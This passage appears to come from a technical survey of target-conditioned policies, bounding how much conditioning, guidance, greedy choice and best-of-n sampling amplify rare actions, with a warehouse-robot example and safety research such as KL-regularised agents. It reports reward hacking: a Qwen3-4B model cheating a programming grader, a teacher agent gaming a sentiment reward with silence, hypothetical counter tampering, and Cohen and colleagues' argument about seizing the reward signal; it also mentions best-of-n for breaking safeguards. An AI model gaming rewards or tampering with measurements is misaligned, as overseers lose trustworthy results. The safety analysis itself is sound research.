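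*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) introduces Doctor, a system that corrects the target when the policy acts. Doctor samples many targets close to the requested one, generates an action for each, estimates each action's value, and executes the action whose estimated value is closest to the requested target. Pei, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the chosen action's true value and the requested target is at most ρ + 2ε, where ρ is the gap for the best candidate in the set and ε is the largest error in the value estimates.

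For a harder test, the highest-return episodes were removed from the Hopper and Walker training-history logs, and returns were then requested across the whole range. The Decision Transformer often missed its targets where the data had been thinned. Doctor stayed closest to the requested values, and it improved as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 300. On three medium logs, the value check reduced the average absolute error from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah, from 12.9 to 10.4 on Hopper and from 28.6 to 12.0 on Walker. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the Hopper difference is within the spread between runs. Policies can also miss low targets. In a maze demonstration, requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

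Both methods make the target more meaningful within the range of returns in the data, but when the target is above that range they make the policy maximise value. Yang and Zhang prove that, as the target grows without limit, their policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value. When every candidate falls short of the target, Doctor picks the highest-valued one, which Pei and colleagues regard as the desired behaviour. In the warehouse, such a policy would take the shortcut on every shift, 1,000 times as often as the operators, although the designer chose return conditioning to avoid a maximiser.

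In Doctor's results on EpiCare, a simulated clinic, a single policy could act more conservatively or more aggressively as the target changed, with a trade-off between clinical return and the risk of adverse events. The researchers could see this trade-off only because the simulation records those events.

For safety costs recorded in the log, Wachi and colleagues found that the mismatch depends on the particular trained model as well as the task, so a developer who retrains a network has to test its targets again.

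### When the policy ignores its target

If the target has no effect, the training loss is lowest when the policy copies the demonstrators' ordinary behaviour, π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) for every g. All likelihood ratios are then 1, so hidden cost stays at the base cost. This is harmless but no better than plain imitation.

Tanaka and colleagues found signs of this in the Decision Transformer's first attention layer, where the state tokens received most of the attention and the return tokens very little, so the actions were largely independent of the target. Their alternative architecture processes the returns separately, then combines them with the states and actions so that the policy does not ignore the return. It reduced the absolute gap between requested and achieved returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari.

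Forcing the network to use the target has the drawback seen in Nguyen and colleagues' altered Decision Transformer. In Yang and Zhang's tests, the architecture from Tanaka's group had an error of 50.2 on the HalfCheetah training-history log, where a policy that ignored its target would have had an error of about 30. On other logs the architecture was among the most accurate, so its average error was 18.6, slightly lower than the Decision Transformer's.

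Ignoring the target often raises the training loss only slightly. The average increase equals the mutual information between the action and the return in a given situation, which measures how much the return helps to predict the action. In the warehouse this is about 0.08 nats per shift, a quarter of the unpredictability in the operators' choice, so a network can lower its loss noticeably by using the return. In Russo's example of two levers with nearly equal success rates, it is only 0.00005 nats. The increase also tends to be small in long episodes, because a single action rarely helps much to predict the final score. If the network also receives the earlier moves as input, it can often infer what kind of player it is copying without using the return.

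A policy that ignores its target imitates the average behavior in its training data, which may differ from the demonstrators' average. Suppose trajectory weighting raises the share of successful shifts in the warehouse training data from 5% to half. A network that ignores the label then takes the shortcut on 1% of shifts, 10 times the operators' rate, and reaches the target on 19%. Ignoring the target can therefore still be harmful, because the weighting itself does some of the conditioning.

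### Blurred and misread targets

A policy might use the target only partly, giving weight w to the exact conditional distribution and 1 − w to the demonstrators' behaviour. For a single decision, its likelihood ratio is at most 1 − w + w/p, which never exceeds 1/p. With w = 1/2 and p = 5%, the warehouse policy takes the shortcut on 1.05% of shifts, has an expected hidden cost of 10.5 units and reaches the target about 20% of the time.

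Over several steps, partly conditioning on a target can be worse than conditioning on it exactly. Consider a warehouse without chance events, where entering the aisle raises an operator's chance of success from 5% to 50% and turning back lowers it to 5% again. Exact conditioning makes entering 10 times as likely and turning back a tenth as likely, so a round trip is exactly as likely as among the operators. A policy that mixes exact conditioning equally with the operators' behaviour at every step multiplies these probabilities by 5.5 and 0.55. These ratios don't cancel, so each round trip becomes about three times as likely. After four round trips, the ratio is 84, which exceeds the exact-conditioning limit of 1/p = 20.

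A network may also blur the requested return with its neighbours. If it can't distinguish two returns at all, the loss is lowest when it pools their episodes in proportion to their frequency. This is the same as conditioning on a wider bin, so p is larger and the limit is tighter. But a network that interpolates between returns may give a rare neighbour much more weight than its frequency justifies. Suppose the target is the band from 100 to 109 parcels, which contains no shortcut shifts, and the network gives 10% weight to the behaviour of shifts that moved 110 or more. The policy then takes the shortcut on 10% of shifts, which is 100 times the operators' rate, although the designer expected a limit of 20.4 from the band's p of 4.9%. Aiming just below the suspicious scores works only if the network separates those scores from the target.

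When a network responds to a target as if it were a different condition, the relevant p is the share of episodes that meet the condition it actually applies. A mistake of scale can cause this. If the log counts parcels and a user enters kilograms, a request for 100 might function as a request for the rarest shifts or for a return nobody achieved. The p that the designer calculated then gives no information about hidden cost relative to the operators.

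The audit with the data's own targets still works in all these cases, as long as the requested label occurs in the log. It doesn't depend on how the network interprets the label.

### Quality markers in language models

The target can be simpler for language models. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways to include human preferences in a model's initial training, across three tasks. The most successful was conditional training, in which the model learns the distribution of text given a score from a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. Conditional training was Pareto-optimal, meaning that none of the other four methods was better at both satisfying preferences and keeping the model capable.

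*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports experiments in which the trainers put one marker before each sentence or line whose score reached a threshold and another before the rest, then prompted the model with the good marker to generate text. The tasks included avoiding toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code.

The target here has only two values, and both occur in the data, so a user can't request a target beyond the data. If 90% of sentences carry the good marker, exact conditioning makes no sentence more than 1.11 times as likely. The limit compounds over a text because the request applies to each sentence. If the share of good sentences doesn't depend on what came before, ten sentences together can become at most 2.9 times as likely. With a share of 50%, the limit is 2 for one sentence and 1,024 for ten.

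Korbak and colleagues' results show that the marker affects what the model writes. The researchers found that pretraining with human preferences satisfied those preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback. But an average preference score can't establish the 1/p bound.

Even with a two-valued marker, an input can fall outside the training distribution if the marker is missing. Conditional training made the model worse on one measure of capability, how well it matched text written by GPT-3, an earlier language model. The thesis conjectures that this happened because GPT-3's text contains no markers, which makes it unfamiliar to a model trained with them. The same issue could arise in generation. For toxicity and personal information, the researchers blocked both markers during generation, so no new marker preceded the later sentences. For code, they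 blocked only the bad marker, so the model could generate the good one again before each line.

Adding markers to an existing model can also lead it to ignore the target. In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers initialized each marker's embedding to the average of all the other tokens' embeddings, plus a little noise. The two markers therefore start out nearly identical, and the model has to learn from the labelled text that they call for different behaviour.

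## Situations the demonstrators never met

The robot can end up in a situation the log doesn't cover, even when its target is common there. Suppose the warehouse robot takes a corner slightly tighter than any operator did and knocks over a stack of parcels. The target is still "at least 100 parcels", which thousands of shifts reached, but the log contains no example of what to do in a blocked aisle. The robot's next action is a guess, and a bad guess takes it further from anything in the log.

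Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe Ross and Bagnell's bound for this kind of drift. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the situations the demonstrators visit, it makes at most about T²ε mistakes over an episode of T steps, because the first mistake can happen at any step and can lead to mistakes at every later step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, that is up to 10 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. Ross and Bagnell's improved training procedure lowers the bound to Tε, but only where the agent can more or less recover from a mistake.

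How bad the drift gets depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound mildly when states and actions are discrete, and a change of loss function may remove the dependence on episode length. The problem is much worse in continuous control, such as steering a robot's joints. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with episode length, even for a learner that does as well as possible in the expert's own situations. Longer demonstrations don't help. In the simulated robot tasks of *To Distill or Decide* (2025), plain imitation also got much worse as episodes got longer. An earlier study of similar tasks had found little deterioration when the model could represent the expert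 exactly, so the main cause may be the model's inability to do so rather than too little data.

In a new situation s, the reweighting formula needs the operators' probabilities β(a|s) and the chance of success P(E|s), and the log supplies neither. The p of 5% describes the log as a whole and may not apply to a blocked aisle. The network still produces an answer by extrapolating. Almost every long history is strictly new, so a situation counts as unfamiliar here only if several models of the operators fit the log equally well but disagree about what the operators would do next.

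### A limit measured from an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, studied how an optimiser can exploit this disagreement. They considered reinforcement learning rather than return conditioning, with an agent that seeks reward while keeping its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a base policy below a set limit. Ideally the base policy would be a trusted person's behaviour, but nobody can write down a person's probabilities, so developers use a model that imitates people.

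In this setting, the agent has a single lifetime with no resets. Humans choose the first k actions, and they are trusted only to avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian learner whose prior includes every computable model of the humans and gives a model with an n-bit program a weight of 2^(−n). The KL limit covers all the agent's remaining actions, under the observations that make the divergence largest.

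Their first result is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Good imitation makes KL(trusted ‖ imitator) small, and the limit makes KL(agent ‖ imitator) small, but the agent can still be infinitely far from the trusted policy. Take a choice between heads and tails, with ε at most 1:

- The trusted policy chooses heads with probability 0.
- The imitator and the agent both choose heads with probability ε/2.

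Then KL(agent ‖ imitator) is 0 and KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(agent ‖ trusted) is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes actions that the trusted policy never takes. An optimiser can therefore exploit the gap that the training loss leaves for rare actions.

Their main theorem concerns new events. Let N be an event that has never happened before, and let K(N) be its complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. Let U be the utility function the agent maximises and v any value below the best that the agent could expect. Then, once N has happened, some policy has an expected utility above v and a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

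Δ = K(N) + K(U) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

Here ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and one can often choose v so that v·ξ is a simple number. The constant d covers the code for a search and some bookkeeping, and doesn't depend on the event or the agent's lifetime.

For every model in the mixture, the proof constructs a twin that makes the same predictions until N happens and then predicts that the humans will follow the high-utility policy. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Because the two make the same predictions before N, no evidence up to then changes their relative weight. So when N happens, the twins together still hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's posterior weight, and the imitator gives every action sequence at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-utility policy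 gives it. The log-ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is therefore at most Δ bits, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

This argument doesn't depend on how well the humans behaved, or directly on k, the amount of training data. More data only raises the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "the step counter reaches T" is a new event at step T, and it is simple whenever T has a short description, as some very large numbers do. An agent with a KL budget can imitate people faithfully, using none of the budget, until a simple new event occurs, and then use all of it.

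The theorem shows only that a high-utility policy is close to the imitator. Concluding that the policy is harmful takes a further premise, that near-maximal reward requires something like seizing control of the reward signal. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so the theorem applies to real networks only by analogy. Switching to a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, doesn't fix the approach. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy copies the trusted one perfectly.

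### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested the argument in practice by training an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without further tuning. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and that score was the reward. The base policy was Mixtral, and the network's design enforced a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token episode.

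With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, but after that Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it couldn't establish this pattern but still moved towards it.

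GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the plain model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length but kept the total budget the same, empty replies became more frequent under the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat one. Behaviour didn't become more normal even though the divergence per token was lower, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence.

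A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who produced Mixtral's data than from Mixtral. This is a guess, since they didn't search the training data. They also did only three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which they discarded because it learned to earn much less reward. They acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple.

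Tightening the limit can remove the odd behaviour, but it can also stop the model from learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. Without a penalty, the model cheated 49.8% of the time under one of the prompts. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the penalty worked largely by preventing learning.

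### Conditioning on top of a credence

A return-conditioned policy doesn't search for reward, so it can't use up a budget as the Mixtral agent did. But it does reweight an imitator's distribution, which may include odd behaviours. Suppose that in the blocked aisle the imitator assigns probability 2^(−20), about one in a million, to some reward-seeking behaviour that always meets E, such as tampering with the parcel counter. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on E multiplies this probability by 1/p, where p is now the imitator's probability of meeting E from that situation.

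| Imitator's chance of meeting E | Behaviour after conditioning | Most an optimiser could do with the same KL divergence, log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.002% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 71% |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 99.8% |

The last column shows why the Mixtral result doesn't transfer directly. As with the warehouse shortcut, a KL limit still lets an optimiser use all of its allowed divergence on one rare behaviour. At p = 5%, the optimiser can tamper about 13,500 times as often as the conditioned policy does.

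The protection weakens as p falls, and p may be far lower here than in the log as a whole, as in the shifts with a broken conveyor. With parcels all over the aisle, ordinary work may reach the target only once in 10,000 tries. When ordinary work almost never succeeds, most of the remaining successes come from tampering.

All these increases are relative to the imitator. Operators who would never tamper with the counter have zero probability of doing so, so the likelihood ratio relative to them is infinite at every p. Suppose tampering has a hidden cost of a billion units. The operators' base cost includes none of it. Each time such a situation arises, the expected hidden cost is about 950 units for the imitator, 19,000 for the policy conditioned at 5%, and 9.5 million for the policy conditioned at 0.01%.

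The effect of conditioning depends heavily on the credence. The program lengths in the theorem could easily add up to hundreds of bits, and if the credence were 2^(−200), a 5% condition, which supplies only 4.3 bits, would make no practical difference. That is a good reason to think mild conditioning much safer than optimisation under a generous KL budget. But in the Mixtral experiment, a budget of 29 bits (20 nats) was enough to produce a very unhuman habit, which is a reason not to rely on this argument. Conditioning on a high count also won't favour tampering unless the network has learned that tampering raises the count.

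Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behaviour. This is compatible with the 2024 paper, because a one-in-a-million credence is a small problem when nothing selects for it. Return conditioning adds some selection, and p determines how much.

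### Confidence without data

Neural policies trained by imitation often become overconfident in unfamiliar situations, where an ideal Bayesian would hedge. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) reports this problem in policies for simulated robots. Such a policy usually outputs a mean action and a variance. On a door-opening task with a robot hand, the variance was small near the demonstrations, as it should be, but fell almost to zero away from them. Training fits the mean and variance to the expert's data, which has no examples that would keep the variance high elsewhere.

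The collapse in variance severely harmed learning. A KL penalty pulls the agent towards the imitator's mean with a force that grows as one over the variance, so the agent copies poor predictions most closely where the imitator has the least data. Regularising the imitator and ensembling several networks did not fully prevent the collapse, and setting a minimum variance did not fix the learning problem. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, did fix it. Rudner and colleagues gave several imitators the same mean actions and changed only the variance. Agents trained with the neural networks' variances opened the door at most 20% of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variance opened it nearly always.

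The 1/p limit becomes an obstacle for a return-conditioned policy when the imitator is overconfident. Suppose that the imitator gives a probability of 99.9999% to driving the robot on through the parcels and 0.0001% to stopping, and that driving on succeeds 5% of the time and stopping always succeeds. Conditioning on success then raises the probability of stopping only to 0.002%. The policy stays within the limit relative to the imitator, but it may be doing something no operator would have done.

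The kind of failure to expect probably depends on the model. Rudner and colleagues studied small networks with continuous actions and at most a few dozen demonstrations, while Mixtral is a large network that chooses from 32,000 tokens. Neither experiment involved a return-conditioned policy.

### Asking instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with the learner from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and with the leftover probability the learner asks the demonstrator to act. For example, if one model predicts that operators turn left 60% of the time and right 40%, and another predicts 30% and 70%, the learner turns left 30% of the time, turns right 40%, and asks for help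 the other 30%. The learner never takes an action on its own if any plausible model gives it zero probability.

If the set is wide enough, it contains the true demonstrator at all times with high probability. The imitator's probability for any action is then never above the demonstrator's, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

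The same property would repair the 1/p bound. Write ν(a) for the cautious imitator's probability of action a, and p̂ for its total probability of meeting E, counting requests for help as failures. A policy conditioned on this imitator takes action a with probability

ν(a) · P(E|a) / p̂ ≤ ν(a) / p̂ ≤ β(a) / p̂.

No action becomes more than 1/p̂ times as likely as it was among the demonstrators, in new situations as well as old ones. The designer can compute p̂ from the imitator, without a count from the log. Where the models disagree badly, p̂ is close to zero, and it is more sensible to hand over control than to condition on return.

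Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran a toy test in which a learner took over from an employee who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner had about half a million candidate models of the employee. Over 32,768 time steps, in which the clients would make about 12,000 requests, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime, so requests for help become rare.

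The learner is intractable for anything like a language model, and nobody has trained a leading model this way. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might be a first step, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also concede that staying close to human behavior limits how far a system can surpass people.

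That concession was the main objection in the discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong. One commenter wrote that the plan works until you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third thought reward extrapolates further, since a person might reward a cure for malaria whose intermediate steps no human would have taken. But that example also shows a problem for hidden cost, because the base cost gives no information about steps that no human would have taken.

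Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make use of the imitator's open-mindedness. Their agent maximises reward, and it believes rewards could be as low as −L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After any simple new event, it can't rule out that its reward will be −L from then on, so its expected value drops. If that value falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is at least 2^(K(N)+C), where K(N) is the complexity of event N in bits and C is a constant, the agent never causes N before a mentor has. Guarding against an event one bit more complex therefore requires doubling L, which makes the agent defer to its mentor more readily. The agent is uncomputable, avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and might build a successor without this safeguard.

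Other work does not assume an idealised learner. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that asks a mentor for help and transfers what it learns between similar states can do nearly as well as possible over time while asking less and less often, even when some errors are permanent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can only decline to act when an input looks too unfamiliar. This suits the warehouse robot, which can stop in a blocked aisle and wait, but would not suit a car in the fast lane, where stopping may be the most dangerous action available.

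## Greedy choice, guidance and best-of-n sampling

The 1/p bound applies to a policy that samples its actions from the conditional distribution. Many systems instead take the most likely action, output an average, or exaggerate the effect of the target. Each of these methods can exceed the bound even when the model has learned the conditional distribution perfectly.

### The most likely action

Suppose the demonstrators took a harmful action 2% of the time, the action always met the condition, and p is 5%. Conditioning raises its probability to 2%/5% = 40%, the limit of 20 times the demonstrators' rate. If two harmless actions have conditional probability 30% each, the harmful one is the most likely. A greedy policy always takes the most likely action, so it takes the harmful one every time, 50 times as often as the demonstrators did.

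The possible excess grows with the number of actions. Among K actions, the most likely one has a conditional probability of at least 1/K, so the demonstrators took it with probability at least p/K. Greedy choice therefore makes it at most K/p times as likely as it was under the demonstrators. With p = 5%, this bound is 60 for three actions and 640,000 for a language model choosing among 32,000 tokens.

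Whether greedy choice does harm can depend on how finely the log divides behaviour. In the warehouse, the conditioned policy does skilled work with probability 80%, so a greedy policy does skilled work on every shift, reaches the target 40.4% of the time and never takes the shortcut. If the log also records the route, and skilled and ordinary work each use 50 equally common routes, then each skilled route has a conditional probability of 1.6% and each ordinary route 0.36%. The shortcut, at 2%, is now the most likely option, so the greedy policy takes it on every shift, at a hidden cost of 1,000 units, although the operators behaved as before.

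Lowering the temperature is a common way to favour likely options without always choosing the top one, but it has the same weakness. At a temperature of 1/2, the policy squares each probability and rescales. This cuts the shortcut's probability from 2% to 0.06% in the first log and raises it to 2.9% in the second.

### The average action

For continuous actions, the Decision Transformer outputs a single averaged action instead of a probability distribution, and Chen and colleagues' published pseudocode passes that action to the environment without sampling.

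Suppose a pallet blocks the aisle and extends 0.8 metres to either side of the centre line. Half the operators pass 1 metre to the left of the line and half pass 1 metre to the right, so the average sends the robot into the pallet. Conditioning on success doesn't solve this. If 80% of the successful operators passed on the left, the average moves to 0.6 metres left of centre, where the robot still hits the pallet. No operator took that path, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the base cost gives no limit on the robot's cost.

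Adding randomness around the average is not enough either. The Gaussian that best fits an even split between left and right is centred on the pallet with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and its samples hit the pallet 58% of the time. The output has to be able to represent two separate routes. One could divide the range of positions into bins and learn a probability for each, or use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action in small steps.

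### Guidance

Flow-matching policies often come with classifier-free guidance, a technique that spread from image generation. During training, the trainer hides the label on a random share of the examples, so that one network learns both the demonstrators' ordinary behaviour β and the conditional behaviour π. When the policy acts, the network makes both predictions at every small step, and the sampler multiplies the difference between them by a weight w. Ideally, the resulting actions follow the distribution

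π_w(a) ∝ β(a) · (π(a)/β(a))^w.

Setting w = 0 gives plain imitation, w = 1 gives exact conditioning, and a larger w exaggerates the difference between the two. Some papers offset this scale. In *ACG* (2025), a paper on robot policies, 0 means exact conditioning, so 1 corresponds to w = 2.

Since π(a)/β(a) = P(E|a)/p, the guided policy takes each action in proportion to β(a) · P(E|a)^w. With w = 2, this is the mix of methods among operators who would reach the target on two independent shifts in a row. The guided policy therefore has its own version of the bound:

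π_w(a)/β(a) ≤ 1/p_w, where p_w = 𝔼[P(E|a)^w].

In the warehouse, p_2 is 1.73%, so the limit rises from 20 to 58, and the shortcut reaches it.

| Guidance weight w | Takes the shortcut | Reaches the target | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact conditioning) | 2.0% | 34.5% | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3.7% | 41.3% | 37 |
| 2 | 5.8% | 43.7% | 58 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 48.3% | 133 |
| 5 | 48.4% | 69.3% | 484 |

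At first, guidance helps mainly by replacing ordinary work with skilled work. Above w = 2 there is almost no ordinary work left to replace, and further gains come from the shortcut.

Since p_w is never below p^w, the ratio is at most 1/p^w, a bound that can be computed without knowing p_w. For p = 5% and w = 2, the bound is 400. The ratio comes close to it when nearly all actions succeed equally often and one very rare action always succeeds.

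In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove that a guided policy achieves at least as much expected return as the demonstrators for any w ≥ 0, provided the label becomes more likely as an action's expected return rises. The proof assumes exact value estimates and exact sampling from π_w, and it does not bound anything the return leaves out.

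Guidance is harmless in one special case, when the label depends only on whether an action's expected return is above average and not on how the episode turned out. P(E|a) is then 0 or 1 for every action, so raising it to any positive power changes nothing. In the warehouse, this label covers skilled work and the shortcut, which together make up 10% of shifts. The policy takes the shortcut 1% of the time at every w above zero, as a 10% quantilizer would. Frans and colleagues used a label of this kind, with estimated values, and found that changing w still improved performance. Real networks evidently don't follow the ideal formula closely enough for a designer to rely on this exception.

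### What happened as the weight grew

In Frans and colleagues' simulations, stronger guidance usually raised performance until the policy diverged. On tasks where the label is a goal to reach, increasing w from 1 to 3 raised success from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a cube-moving task with camera images as input. Success fell slightly on a few tasks.

Robot experiments give more reason for caution. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The trainers label each action "positive" or "negative" according to its advantage, meaning how much better things went afterwards than a separate network had predicted. The model is then given the positive label when it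 acts.

They set the threshold so that about 30% of the data is positive in the first stage of training and usually about 40% in later stages, though they used 10% for one laundry task. If these shares held in every situation, the limit on a single decision would be 3.3, 2.5 and 10, respectively. By default the model acts with w = 1. The final version more than doubled successful completions per hour on the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. New data from the robots and corrections by human operators also contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, but it suggests that a mild condition without extra guidance can be useful.

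Amin and colleagues found that high weights push actions towards the edge of what the model has learned, which can cause "overly aggressive motions". They prefer to adjust the threshold, adding weights of about 1.5 to 2.5 where that helps. Moving the threshold from 30% to 10% raises the worst-case limit from 3.3 to 10, while raising w to 2.5 with p kept at 10% increases it to 10^2.5, or about 316.

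Guidance that strengthens a written instruction instead of a score has similar problems. According to *Habilis-β* (2026), strong guidance makes a robot follow its instruction more actively, but a weight far above 1 can make its movements too aggressive. The paper therefore shrinks each guided step to the length of the unguided one. This steadies the movement but doesn't correct its exaggerated direction, so it doesn't restore a limit on the likelihood ratio. In *SENTINEL* (2025), a humanoid robot followed commands more closely as the weight rose from 1 to 5, but its success rate fell. *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025) applied guidance to a predicted future camera view and got its best result, 96% success, at a weight of 1.

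Researchers continue to use weights above 1, as *DistAL* (2026) does with an advantage label like the one above. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) instead drops the conditional model. A small network estimates the value of each action, and the sampler adjusts the action to raise that estimate. Success on six tasks with a physical robot rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The 1/p bound doesn't apply because the method doesn't condition on an event E with probability p. Frans and colleagues warn that following a predictor's gradient in this way can work like an adversarial attack on it, especially for actions outside the data.

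These experiments measured success and how well the robot followed instructions, not how often it took rare actions.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from a model that imitates the demonstrators, scores them, and uses the one with the highest score. It needs no conditional model. As with any choice among n independent draws, no option becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the imitation model.

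Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for the case where no two options have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws is y with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

F(y) − F⁻(y) is the probability of y in a single draw, and the slope of x^n is at most n between 0 and 1, so best-of-n sampling again makes y at most n times as likely as a single draw does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences for best-of-n, and its formula becomes log n in the limiting case that measures the largest likelihood ratio.

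Suppose the warehouse system draws 20 ways of working and uses the one with the highest expected success. It takes the shortcut if at least one draw is the shortcut, which has probability 1 − 0.999^20 = 1.98%. It reaches the target on 36.8% of shifts at a hidden cost of 19.8 units, both slightly better than with exact conditioning.

The factor of n holds for any scoring rule, even a badly flawed one, because it depends only on the draws. But the system must score candidates before acting. A language model can easily do this by writing 20 answers and sending one. A robot can't try 20 shifts and keep the best, so it needs a simulator or an estimate of each action's value.

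Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n draws beats a single draw at most n/(n+1) of the time. Going from n = 20 to n = 1,000 raises this bound only from 95.2% to 99.9%, while the shortcut's probability goes from 2% to 63%. They conclude that n below 1,000 gives very good trade-offs between win rate and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at most log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 1,000 that is only 5.9 nats, but a rare output can still become up to 1,000 times as likely. They also note that other researchers use best-of-n to break language models' safeguards. An attacker who draws n answers and keeps the most harmful one can make a rare harmful answer up to n times as likely.

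The limit also depends on how much text each choice covers. If a model writes 20 complete answers and keeps one, no answer can become more than 20 times as likely. In blockwise best-of-n, the model chooses again after each block of text. Beirami and colleagues say this generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth of the samples. However, the limits for each block multiply, so ten blocks with n = 2 can make an answer up to 1,024 times as likely.

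Best-of-n also starts from a learned imitator, which has its own training error. With an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats, the imitator can put about 0.01% probability on an action the demonstrators almost never took, and choosing the best of 20 samples can raise this to 0.2%. A conditional model with the same excess loss and p = 5% has the same worst case, but the imitator is easier to test because it has only one setting. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that the sampling takes a lot of computation for a small gain in ability.

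### A cap on the ratio

A designer can also limit the ratio while the policy runs. Let π be the distribution the policy would use, whether greedy, guided or conditioned on an unusual target, and let m be the target-averaged policy. The cap keeps at most m(a)/p of the probability of each action and spreads what is left over in proportion to m:

π_cap(a) = min(π(a), m(a)/p) + ρ · m(a), where ρ = 1 − Σ_a min(π(a), m(a)/p).

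The first term is at most m(a)/p. The leftover ρ is at most 1, so the second term is at most m(a). Therefore

π_cap(a)/m(a) ≤ 1/p + 1.

With p = 5%, the limit is 21. The system can apply the cap without computing ρ. It draws an action a from π, keeps it with probability min(1, m(a)/(p·π(a))), and otherwise draws a replacement from m. In the first example above, the greedy policy with the cap takes the harmful action 41.2% of the time instead of 100%. That is still 20.6 times the demonstrators' rate.

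The cap makes no difference to a policy that samples normally at a target from the data, because that policy is already within 1/p of its own average. With guidance, a capped policy can improve on exact conditioning. At w = 2 in the warehouse, the cap reduces the shortcut from 5.8% to 2.0%, and the policy still reaches the target on 40.0% of shifts. A 5% quantilizer reaches it on 41.6% at about the same hidden cost. The advantage is lost if the weight is too large. At w = 5, the cap rejects nearly half of the draws, and most of the replacements are ordinary work.

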